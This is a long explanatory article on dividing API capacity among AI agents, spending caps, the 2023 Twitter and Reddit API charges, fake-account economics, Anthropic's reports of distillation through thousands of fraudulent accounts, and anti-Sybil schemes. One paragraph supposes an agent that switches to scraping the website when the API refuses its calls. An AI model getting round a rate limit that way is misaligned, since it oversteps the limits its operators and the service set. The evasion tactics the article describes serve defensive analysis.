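Tiers set the loosest limits for the senders that can afford the most traffic. Suppose a growing loop starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and runs on Astra at the full token limit. For a Build customer, it costs at least $10 a minute and reaches the monthly limit of $500 by 6:50 p.m. For a Grow customer, it costs $400 a minute and reaches the monthly limit of $200,000 at about 2:20 a.m. on Saturday. By then, it has used 20 billion tokens, 400 times as many as the Build customer's loop. OpenAI's limit on how fast traffic may grow could delay reaching the spending limit by almost two hours, but nobody may be in the office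 until Monday.

A faster model would speed up the loop about the missing parcel, but a higher tier would not, because the loop has only one message in transit at a time. If the model takes nine of the ten seconds between messages, a mode 14 times as fast cuts the gap to about 1.6 seconds and raises the traffic from six messages a minute to about 37.

The argument that heavy users pay for their usage also leaves out the cost to the recipients of their messages. If a large shop's runaway agent writes to a small carrier's agent, the shop pays for its own messages, but the carrier pays for the replies. The carrier would probably reach its monthly limit first and have to stop answering its other customers, while the shop's agent could move on to another recipient. A customer's payment history with a model provider is therefore a poor reason for other services to accept more of its traffic.

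### Four ways to divide the same capacity

A service that receives messages from agents can divide its capacity without following the model providers' tiers. Suppose the carrier's tracking service can answer 120 requests a minute, and three shops want 280 between them:

- A jeweller has one agent, wants 20 requests a minute and pays the carrier $600 a month.
- A bookshop has two agents, wants 60 and pays $120.
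- An electronics chain has nine agents, wants 200 and pays $480.

The table shows how many requests each shop could use under four rules:

| Rule | Jeweller | Bookshop | Electronics chain | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per agent | 10 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Equal per owner | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Proportional to payment | 20 | 12 | 48 | 40 |
| Max-min fair among owners | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If every agent has the same quota, the chain gets three-quarters of the capacity because it has three-quarters of the agents, and it could get more by registering extra agents.

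Equal quotas per owner remove that advantage but waste capacity. The jeweller receives 40 and needs only 20. Quotas based on fees waste even more in this example, because the jeweller's fee entitles it to 60. The carrier could divide the unused 40 between the other two in proportion to their fees, which would bring the bookshop to 20 and the chain to 80. Google Cloud does something similar when it lets customers above their thresholds use spare capacity.

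Max-min fairness raises every owner's share equally until one has all it wants, then divides the rest among the others in the same way. Here all three reach 20, which is all the jeweller wants, and the other two share the remaining 100. An owner can then get more only by taking capacity from one that has the same amount or less. But the chain pays four times as much as the bookshop for the same quota, so the carrier might struggle to sell the chain an expensive contract.

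The rules also differ in how well they contain a faulty agent. If one of the chain's agents gets stuck in a loop and sends 1,000 requests a minute, an equal quota per agent limits it to ten. The other rules protect the jeweller and the bookshop, but the faulty agent could still crowd out the chain's other agents, as in the Sentry example. The carrier could avoid this by dividing its capacity fairly among owners, then each owner's share fairly among its agents.

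### Spending alerts and limits that stop traffic

Customers can also set limits on their own spending, but some of these settings only produce a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts from hard limits:

| Control | At the set amount | Does traffic stop? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification | No |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests return a 429 | Yes, after a short delay |
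| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests normally return a 400 | Yes |
| Anthropic's monthly cap for the tier | Requests return a 429 | Yes |

OpenAI's monthly spend limit stops traffic only if the customer turns on the option "Enforce a hard limit". A limit on a project stops only that project, much like Anthropic's workspace limits, while a limit on the organisation stops all of its projects.

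OpenAI's project limits have not always worked this way. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer set a $1 budget on a test project and got a warning email after exceeding it, but could still make calls. OpenAI's support team confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits at the time.

For Anthropic customers who keep everything in the default workspace, a spend limit there might not count or stop some use, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agents itself. The customer's organisation-wide limit does cover those sessions.

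Customers can exceed even a hard limit, and OpenAI warns that a small amount of extra use may get through while the limit takes effect. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that a project's spend cap on the Gemini API has a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers have to pay for whatever they use in that time. Where Google's separate limit on spending in any ten minutes applies, it would keep the excess to roughly $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on the higher tiers.

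## The Twitter and Reddit API restrictions of 2023

Twitter and Reddit let outside programs use their APIs for free for years, then began to charge in 2023. They charged only for the APIs, so people and programs that imitated people could still use the websites and apps.

### Twitter ends free access

On February 2, 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API a week later and offer a "paid basic tier" instead. The API's users included bots and researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023). Twitter gave no price at first, but Computing's *Twitter to ditch free API access* noted that premium access started at $99 a month at the time. It predicted that the change would mainly affect small developers whose bots earned little or nothing. Twitter soon moved the deadline to February 13, according to a user in the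 forum thread *Twitter ending free api access*. Twitter also introduced a $5,000-a-month plan, which Michigan Public (2023) described as too expensive for most developers and academics.

Under a flat fee, programs that send few messages pay the most per message. At $100 a month, a bot that posts four flood warnings a day pays about 83 cents per post, while a spam account that posts 3,000 advertisements a month pays about three cents. A rate limit, by contrast, restricts only heavy senders.

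In July 2023, Twitter (renamed X that month) also capped how many posts each user could read in a day. The cap covered the website and apps, so it could affect scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) that avoided the API, but it affected people too. If the cap were 1,000 posts a day, a keen reader might reach it in an evening, while someone scraping a million posts a day could spread the work over 1,000 accounts.

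### Reddit's price and Apollo's bill

From July 1, 2023, Reddit charged $0.24 for every 1,000 API calls. TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* reports that apps could still make up to 100 calls a minute for free if they used OAuth, a standard way for a program to prove it has permission to use an account. Apps without OAuth could make up to ten a minute. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that 90 percent of apps were within these limits.

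Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit on a phone, was far above them. Its developer, Christian Selig, learned the price a month before it took effect. Apollo had made seven billion calls the month before, according to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Would Need to Pay $20 Million Per Year* (2023). The bill would have been:

7 billion ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

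The average user made 344 calls a day, which would have cost about $2.50 a month, more than double the price of a subscription. Selig also sold an upgrade called Apollo Pro for a single payment of $4.99, which would have covered one user's calls for two months.

Apollo's seven billion calls a month came to about 162,000 a minute, some 1,600 times the free allowance of 100. But the average user made only one call every four minutes. Reddit counts calls by OAuth client ID, which identifies an app (Bundzylo, 2026, *Reddit API Pricing 2026*), so everyone who used Apollo shared the same allowance. If Reddit had counted by user, as GitHub does, nearly all of Apollo's traffic would have been free.

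Selig complained that Reddit had promised a reasonable price and had said it would not behave like Twitter. In a statement quoted by 512 Pixels, he compared Reddit's $12,000 for 50 million calls with Twitter's $42,000 for 50 million tweets. The two prices are hard to compare because one call can return many comments.

### Spam, training data and control

Musk said that Twitter had to charge to end automated spam, Fortune (2023) reported. Twitter's developer account also called the company's data "among the world's most powerful data sets" in a post quoted by Engadget (2023). Huffman's main reason was that companies had trained language models on Reddit's comments for free, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). He also said that Reddit had to support itself and could no longer subsidise businesses that used large amounts of data.

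A price per call is a poor way to charge for training data. If each call returns 100 comments, an AI company that wants a billion comments needs ten million calls, which cost $2,400. Within the free allowance, it could collect them in about ten weeks. Apollo made almost ten million calls every hour, so a price that was trivial for a bulk buyer of data was ruinous for an app whose users kept loading new pages. To charge for the value of the data, Reddit needs contracts that limit how a buyer may use it, and it does require a separate agreement for commercial use.

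Critics thought the companies mainly wanted revenue and control. Gizmodo (2023) linked Twitter's fees to the debts from Musk's purchase. TechTarget noted that Reddit could show more advertisements if people used its own app, which would help it before its planned stock market listing. In a call with Reddit that he published, Selig treated the $20 million as Apollo's "opportunity cost", the income Reddit missed because people used Apollo instead of its own app. He half-jokingly offered to give up the app for $10 million.

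The two readings overlap, since Huffman openly wanted Reddit to earn more, but they differ on whom Reddit wanted to charge. If Reddit was targeting AI companies, it could have exempted apps that only displayed its pages to people, but it didn't.

### Who left and who stayed

In June 2023, nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active communities went private in protest, according to Fortune. Some reopened after 48 hours. Reddit kept its API price, and two popular apps, Apollo and Reddit Is Fun, closed.

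Waltenberger and colleagues followed users of these apps from January to November 2023 and found that 22 percent left Reddit permanently. Many observers had predicted that users would leave in large numbers, but most of those who stayed probably moved to Reddit's own app or website, where Reddit could show them advertisements.

Reddit said the fees would apply only to apps that needed high usage limits, Fortune reported. Twitter's vaguer announcement did not mention exceptions for researchers, and fact-checkers told Poynter (2023) that they did not know what would happen to the tools they relied on. Twitter's fees also threatened accounts that automatically post news of natural disasters and extreme weather.

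Musk presented Twitter's restrictions as a defence against spam, but they made spam harder to measure because researchers who studied it were among those who lost access. *Social Bots* (2023) reports that many projects based on Twitter data stopped, including studies of spammers and bots. Before the change, researchers could pool their API keys to collect the whole public stream of tweets, which no single quota allowed. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) argues that without the API, outsiders can neither identify networks of bots nor check whether detection programs still work. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who kept their old data.

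Spam operators could get around the API restrictions. giovanh (2023), a critic of Reddit's charges, pointed out that Reddit's website and official app used the same API as Apollo. Anyone could also get the data for a discussion by adding ".json" to its web address. On Twitter, a program could record the web requests behind an action and repeat them. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes this technique for calls that the API did not officially support.

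The same survey describes malicious bots that did use the official API and constantly checked its limits, such as 350 requests an hour, to stay below them. Some spammers must therefore have faced Twitter's fee. How many paid, switched to another method or gave up is unknown.

### Inauthentic accounts on X

The best available measurements come from Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, published in the journal PLOS ONE. They collected English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 9, 2023, by searching for common words such as "thing" during short, random periods each day. After reducing the earlier data to match the later sample, they had about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts.

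They looked for groups of accounts that seemed to act together, using three tests:

1. Two accounts used at least three hashtags in exactly the same order.
2. They reposted unusually similar sets of posts.
3. They were active in the same half-hour periods unusually often.

Each test identified about 4,000 to 4,800 accounts. The number of posts from coordinated accounts did not change significantly between the six months before Musk's purchase in October 2022 and the months after it under any of the tests.

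They also calculated bot scores, which run from zero for a typical person to five for an obvious bot. Scores were significantly higher for 100 random accounts from after the purchase than for 100 from before. When the researchers chose accounts by picking random posts, which gives more weight to accounts that post often, the increase was not significant. The number of bots may have grown without an increase in posts from them. Posts that named a cryptocurrency or stock with a dollar sign had been declining before the purchase but increased afterwards. Such posts often contain spam, though many are genuine.

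These results contradict the claim that Musk had defeated the bots, but they are weak evidence about API fees. Hickey and colleagues compared periods before and after the purchase, rather than before and after free access ended. About three and a half months of the "after" period came before Twitter's February deadline, and all of it came before the July cap on reading. Musk also dismissed many of the staff who fought spam, so the fees could have reduced spam while other changes increased it.

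One of the three tests for coordination wrongly classified the National Basketball Association's account as part of a coordinated network, and all three probably missed many coordinated accounts. X's restrictions also cut off the researchers' API access while they were collecting data, so their sample for 2023 covers five minutes a day instead of 25.

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also cautions that average bot scores can rise because people leave a platform, even if no new bots join. An expert whose comments were published by Science Media Centre España said the newer study is more robust because it covers a longer period, but a longer period doesn't solve this problem.

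### The cost of going around a fee

Whether a fee stops a program depends on how much its traffic is worth to its owner and how much it costs to reach the platform another way. Suppose a volunteer values a flood-warning bot at $20 a month, while a spam operator earns $500 a month from one account. Both use the platform's free API until the platform starts charging $100 a month for it. A program that controls an ordinary web browser can do the same work for $30 a month, including the cost of replacing blocked accounts.

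The volunteer stops running the bot, because both options cost more than it is worth. The spam operator moves to the browser and still earns $470. Raising the fee to $5,000 would not change either decision. To stop the spam operator, the platform would have to raise the cost of using the browser above $500, for example by blocking accounts faster.

The gap between the two is wider in practice, because a volunteer who publishes a bot under a real name, or a company with customers, has more to lose from breaking the platform's rules than someone who already sends spam.

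A fee still has some effect on programs that can avoid it. The spam operator pays $30 for access that used to be free, and so would a scraper using the same route. This removes spam that earns less than $30 a month per account. The platform also loses information when programs avoid the API, because it can count and switch off a program with an API key much more easily than one that imitates a person using a browser.

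The same calculation applies to a cap. If an agent may make 100 calls a minute through the API but can also read pages through a browser without a key, the cap doesn't limit its total traffic. An honest owner may respect the cap anyway, the way many TCP senders slow down without being forced to. But an agent told only to finish the job might try the website when the API refuses its calls.

### Reddit closes more entrances

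Reddit has since restricted several of the means of access it left open in 2023. According to Postpone, a service for scheduling posts, Reddit first ended self-service keys and required its approval for every new application. This made it harder for one developer to collect several free allowances under different names.

On September 30, 2026, Reddit announced a schedule for closing the rest of the public API. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, notes that as recently as August, Reddit had promised to support limited public access.

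| Way into Reddit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Public API | No new requests for access after October 31, 2026; unregistered apps start to lose access on January 12, 2027; closes in March 2027 |
| RSS feeds, which let programs check for new posts | End on November 13, 2026 |
| Old Reddit, the site's earlier design | Already requires a login; will soon be open only to moderators and people who used it in the past six months |
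| Reddit's own Developer Platform | Becomes the main route for bots and moderation tools |
| Commercial agreements | Remain available to companies that can reach one |

Reddit blamed RSS for large-scale scraping and automated abuse. A program can read a feed without logging in, so Reddit can't count its requests against a user's quota. Closing RSS and restricting Old Reddit leaves fewer ways to read the site in bulk without an identity that Reddit can tie requests to.

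These changes affect many harmless programs too. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, quotes a moderator who learns about new posts only through RSS. Moderators can use a replacement that sends alerts to the chat service Discord, but Reddit offers other readers no replacement. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to the Developer Platform. Reddit pays $1,000 to each eligible app that completes the move. Its $1 million fund is enough for 1,000 apps, or about seven percent of those registered.

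Payment does not guarantee access either. GummySearch, which analysed Reddit discussions for customers, had to close after failing to agree on a commercial licence with Reddit. Reddit has not announced a new price since 2023, according to Bundzylo, but the $0.24 rate matters less because Reddit also decides who may buy access.

Reddit has also become stricter about automated posting. Postpone reports that over 18 months, Reddit increasingly removed posts made through the API, reduced their reach or restricted the accounts behind them. Postpone now prepares each post and leaves the customer to publish it in Reddit's own app, which takes about 20 seconds and so limits one person to about three posts a minute.

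## When extra identities are worth more than they cost

Reddit's approval process makes it harder for one developer to collect ten free allowances. Many services have no such check and give a new quota to anyone who opens another account. If an account costs ten cents, an owner has a reason to get another whenever the extra quota is worth more than that.

### Telling one owner from ten

Suppose ten unfamiliar agents each ask the parcel carrier for a separate quota. The carrier wants to know whether they belong to ten owners or one. Douceur proves in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without an authority to vouch for the agents, the carrier can't reliably find out, except under conditions that no large network meets.

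Without an authority, the carrier can test the agents itself or rely on agents it has already accepted. Douceur shows how both methods fail:

1. A test can only show that a sender has enough of some resource, such as storage or computing power. It has to be easy enough for the weakest honest sender, so an owner with 50 times that sender's resources can pass as 50 agents.
2. The carrier would have to test everyone at the same moment. If it tests agents as they arrive, one computer can pass under one name today and another tomorrow, without end.
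3. If three accepted agents are enough to vouch for a new one, an owner who gets three identities accepted can add any number of others.
4. Agents that test newcomers on each other's behalf must also do so simultaneously. If 300 agents test at different times and three vouchers are enough, even the weakest computer can present a different name to each group of three and obtain 100 identities.

Storage tests can partly solve the second problem. The carrier could give each agent a large amount of data to keep and ask for random excerpts from time to time. But the data would have to fill most of the agent's storage, which would leave honest agents little room for their work.

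Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. A service that counts by internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warns that these organisations can weaken such a service by changing how they allocate addresses, even if the service's own software stays the same.

The proof is about telling owners apart with confidence. A rate limit can work with less certainty, because it only has to make a second identity not worth getting.

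### Why newcomers get worse treatment

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick study what happens when people can discard a bad reputation by changing their name. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get one point each. If both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

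If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and this threat keeps them honest. If new names are free, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again, earning two points a round instead of one. The others can prevent this by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick analyse one such arrangement, which they call "paying dues", where established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

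Honest newcomers owe these dues too. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than one with dues. The dues take a little over half a point from each player on average. That is about 5 percent of the total for players who stay ten rounds on average, and 11 percent for those who stay five. An agent that its owner creates for one task and then deletes would always be a newcomer.

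In Friedman and Resnick's eBay example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. Lower quotas for new accounts, like those Moltbook introduced in February, are another kind of dues. Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts less efficient than dues that go to established players, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. This objection is weaker for a busy service, which can give the unused capacity to other customers.

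An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would be harder on poor players than on rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A rich player gains one point by cheating once. A fee high enough to cancel that gain would cost a poor player the equivalent of 100 points, ten times what a lifetime of cooperation is worth.

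### The break-even quota

To set a newcomer quota or a fee, a service needs an idea of what an extra identity is worth. It pays for itself when

quota × value per message × lifetime > identity cost

The quota is in messages a day. The value per message is what the owner gains from one more message, minus the cost of writing it. The lifetime is the expected number of days before the service blocks the account.

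If an account can send 100 messages a day, each worth a tenth of a cent, and lasts ten days, it brings in 100 × $0.001 × 10 = $1. At an identity cost of 30 cents, the owner makes 70 cents and can repeat this with as many accounts as there are messages worth sending. The break-even quota is $0.30 ÷ ($0.001 × 10) = 30 messages a day. The service could also change the other terms:

| Change | Messages sent | Value | Identity cost | Owner's gain |
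|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| 20 messages a day throughout | 200 | $0.20 | $0.30 | −$0.10 |
| 20 a day for the first week, then 100 | 440 | $0.44 | $0.30 | $0.14 |
| Detection after two days | 200 | $0.20 | $0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Dearer identities | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |

A low quota for newcomers has to last almost as long as the account does to ensure that an extra account makes a loss. In this example, one week isn't enough, but nine days is. For those nine days, an honest shop that needs to send 60 messages a day could send only a third of them.

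Faster detection leaves less time to gather evidence, so the service is likely to block more honest customers. Suppose it has 10,000 honest accounts and 500 Sybil accounts. Its detector catches 90 percent of the Sybil accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones. The service blocks 450 Sybil accounts and 200 honest ones, so almost a third of the blocked accounts are honest.

A higher identity cost is easier on honest customers who stay. Someone who pays $1.20 and keeps the account for three years pays about a tenth of a cent a day, while someone whose account lasts ten days pays 12 cents a day. But a visitor who wants to send only one message would pay $1.20 for it.

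The service can also combine milder measures. Halving both the account's quota and its lifetime reduces its value to 25 cents, which is less than the account costs.

None of this helps much against valuable messages. If a fraudster earns ten cents a message, the same account brings in $100, and the break-even quota falls to 0.3 messages a day, which is too low for any honest customer. An extra identity is worth nothing to an owner whose messages all fit within one quota, like the shop with its endless exchange about the missing parcel.

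### What a fake account costs

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. In December 2025, researchers at Cambridge launched an index that tracks the price of these verifications daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

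The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies the example above, with messages worth a tenth of a cent and accounts that last ten days:

| Country | Average price of a verification | Break-even quota, messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 324 |
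| United States | $0.26 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 8 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. With a quota of 100 messages a day, extra accounts would lose money if they needed a Japanese number but make a large profit with a British one. A service that accepts numbers from anywhere gets little protection from Japan's rules, because an owner can register an account in one country and use it in another.

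Governments can raise the lowest prices. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registrations on behalf of third parties, and by September sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers.

Prices also vary by platform. A verification costs ten cents on average for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp, which shows an account's phone number to other users. The university mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At ten cents each, verifying them all would have cost $114.

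A working account costs more than a single verification because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. A platform can make identities much more expensive by rejecting a larger share of suspicious registrations, even if the sellers don't change their prices.

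Companies that sell access to language models may also require a payment card, so their accounts probably cost more than these figures.

### The 24,000 accounts

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. They allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers that operate large networks of accounts.

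This comes to about 670 exchanges per account. Even at 50 requests a minute, one account could send that many in under 15 minutes, so a cap on requests per minute is unlikely to explain why the networks were so large. The accounts got around the ban on customers in China, and the resellers replaced any that Anthropic blocked. Anthropic suggests that DeepSeek spread its requests over several accounts to send more of them, improve reliability and avoid detection.

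Usage varied widely around the average. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 per account. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Blocking accounts makes such a network more expensive to run, though perhaps not by enough. If 20,000 accounts last ten days each, the reseller has to replace 2,000 a day, which costs $600 at the 30 cents per account assumed earlier. Detecting accounts twice as fast would raise this to $1,200, still very little for a company that trains language models. Even if accounts cost $10 each, replacing 4,000 a day would cost $40,000, which the reseller could share among its customers.

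Anthropic returned to the subject in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which cites Bloomberg, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. It relied on 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it used all of them during those ten days, each sent fewer than six requests a day on average. Moonshot's exchanges totaled more than 23 million from May to July, compared with the 3.4 million Anthropic reported in February. The two figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at finding the accounts, so they don't show how much the traffic grew.

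These are Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to a request for comment from the broadcaster CNBC, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that one warning sign is an account that sends thousands of requests instead of a few dozen. An account that sends six requests a day would not show this sign. Anthropic therefore also compares accounts with each other, for example to find variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. An ordinary rate limiter can't make this comparison because it counts each identity's requests separately.

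Klein said it was very hard to stop the practice completely but worth the effort to slow it down.

### Stolen and pooled keys

Someone who steals an API key gets an identity without registering one. The key also comes with the victim's payment history, so quotas for newcomers don't apply.

Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* recounts a case that The Register first reported. A company of three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. On February 11 and 12, 2026, somebody used its key for $82,314 worth of requests, mostly to Gemini models, which is as much as the company would normally spend in 38 years. The company said Google had not offered to reduce the bill, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

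The thief spent an average of about $286 every ten minutes over the 48 hours. Google's current limit of $200 per ten minutes for some customers on higher tiers would still have allowed $57,600 in two days. The Tier 1 cap of $250 per month would have stopped the thief on the first day.

A limit based on each customer's own history would have worked better than one meant for large customers. In Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, affected developers call for basic protection against "catastrophic usage anomalies". Google would have stopped the thief after about an hour if it had paused the key at $1,800, ten times the company's usual monthly spending. The same rule could cut off a company whose product suddenly became popular, so the owner would need a quick way to lift the pause.

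Exposed keys are not rare. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports scanning millions of websites and finding nearly 3,000 Google keys that also gave access to Gemini.

Other sellers pool accounts and resell access to them. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes research by the identity company Okta into a service with 881 users. According to its advertisements, the service collects accounts that come with free credit, such as $100 from AWS, and charges customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. An account with $100 of credit therefore brings in $5 to $15, so the service can afford to pay up to that much to get one. If AWS cut the credit to $5, an account would bring in at most 75 cents, but honest newcomers would have much less credit to try the models with.

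Pooling creates the opposite problem to Sybil identities, because the provider counts several customers as one. If one customer's agent gets stuck in a loop, it can use up the quota they all share, and if the provider blocks the account, all of them may lose access. The reseller can also read every prompt, which puts the customers' data at risk.

### Verified owners and signed agents

The remedy that follows most directly from Douceur's proof is an authority that certifies each owner, so that a service can give all of an owner's agents a single shared quota. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers on the subject either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it. The survey also notes that someone has to ensure that every owner gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for this.

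Stock exchanges can check their members thoroughly, but large public services find this harder. On Moltbook, fewer than a tenth of registered agents are linked to a verified person. After its discoveries in February, Anthropic introduced stricter checks for its education, security research and startup programmes, because people exploited these most often to set up fraudulent accounts. This probably means more paperwork for the students and small companies that such programmes are supposed to help.

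Verification can also drive people away. Friedman and Resnick mention online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity.

Signed identities have a more limited use. An agent signs each message with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. Douceur's proof already assumes such identities. Nobody can forge them, but an owner can generate a million key pairs with very little computation. A signature can prevent impersonation and help an agent build a record, but the carrier can't tell from ten signatures whether the agents have ten owners.

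A company could solve this for its own agents by signing all their public keys with a company key, so that the carrier could give them a joint quota. An owner who wanted more would leave some agents' keys unsigned, so the carrier would have to give agents with unsigned keys a much lower quota or none. That would disadvantage honest individuals without a certified company.

### One credential per person

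Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise between real names and disposable ones. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community, for life, without learning which pseudonym it is. They explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope:

1. Anna writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
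2. The intermediary checks her signature and confirms that she has never requested a pseudonym for this community. It then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet.
3. Anna opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to the community, which accepts her under the pseudonym.

In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess Anna's pseudonym if it appeared right after her request, so she should wait a random time before using it. A service could then give each pseudonym one quota and block it permanently after abuse. But this would be harsh on someone who loses a key or whose agent misbehaves because of a bug.

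The intermediary also has to know that Anna is not registering twice. Ford and Strauss, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggest "pseudonym parties", where people collect their pseudonyms in person. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test simultaneously, and it relies on a resource that rich and poor have equally, since everyone has only one body. The organisers would face costs similar to those of an election, and people who missed the date would have to wait for the next one.

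Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, combines several related ideas for online communities, including verifiable credentials (signed digital statements about the holder), proof of personhood (evidence that a distinct human is behind an account) and records of good standing that the holder can't transfer. Makridis argues that these matter because they could let people authenticate themselves without being publicly identified.

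None of these schemes can prevent people from lending out their credentials. If each message is worth a tenth of a cent, a quota of 100 messages a day is worth $3 a month. If enough people will run somebody else's agent under their own credential for $2 a month, a buyer can obtain thousands of quotas, each with a real person behind it. A personhood credential therefore raises the cost of an extra identity to whatever people charge for the use of theirs. The threat of losing the credential for life would lead people to charge more only if they expected the service to catch them.

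### Deposits

A deposit costs honest users less than a fee, because they get it back. In the earlier example, an extra account makes 70 cents, so a deposit of more than 70 cents would remove the profit if the service always kept the money when it blocked an account. If it kept the money for only half of the accounts, the deposit would have to exceed $1.40. The service would also have to hold the deposit for some time after an account was closed, or the owner could get it back by closing the account shortly before the service detected it.

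Friedman and Resnick point out that deposits need a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, while entry fees don't. A service that keeps the deposits it confiscates also has an incentive to find violations. Deposits, like fees, exclude people without spare money, even if the money is eventually returned, while someone who pays with a stolen card risks nothing.

### Anonymous permits

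Blind signatures can also hide which messages come from the same sender. Every day, an issuer signs 100 sealed permits for each owner it has verified, each with a random number inside. The owner's agent attaches one permit to each message. The service checks the issuer's signature and confirms nobody has used the number before. It can therefore enforce a limit of 100 messages a day per owner without learning who sent a message or which messages belong together.

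Unlike pseudonyms, these anonymous rate-limited credentials don't build up a record of behaviour. This protects customers who don't want a service to know everything their agents ask for, but it also makes faulty agents harder to stop. If an agent sends the same question 50 times, the service can't tell whether the requests came from one owner or 50. In the case of the missing parcel, the carrier could still count messages by parcel number, since each message includes it.

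Permits are also easier to trade than accounts. An owner who needs only 20 a day can sell the other 80, and a buyer who collects them from 50 owners can send 4,000 extra messages a day. The issuer could leave thieves fewer permits to steal by handing them out in smaller batches, such as ten at a time during the day. But it could not cut off an owner whose agent was sending spam, because neither the issuer nor the service could tell whose agent it was.

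## Proof of work as a price per message

Proof of work limits traffic without having to identify the sender. A service accepts each message only if it comes with the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computing time to solve but little to check.

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making senders solve a puzzle for each message, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wanted a thousand answers to take about a thousand times as much computation as one. The puzzle would depend on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender could not reuse one answer for many recipients. Solving the puzzle for a personal letter could take about as long as writing the letter. Recipients could exempt their friends, and approved bulk senders could pay an authority that knew a secret shortcut to the answers.

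### How Hashcash works

The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a procedure that works like this for email:

1. The sender combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number in a short text, and computes its hash.
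2. If the hash doesn't begin with k zero bits, the sender changes the number and tries again.
3. The recipient computes the hash once, checks the zeros, the address and the date, and rejects any answer it has received before.

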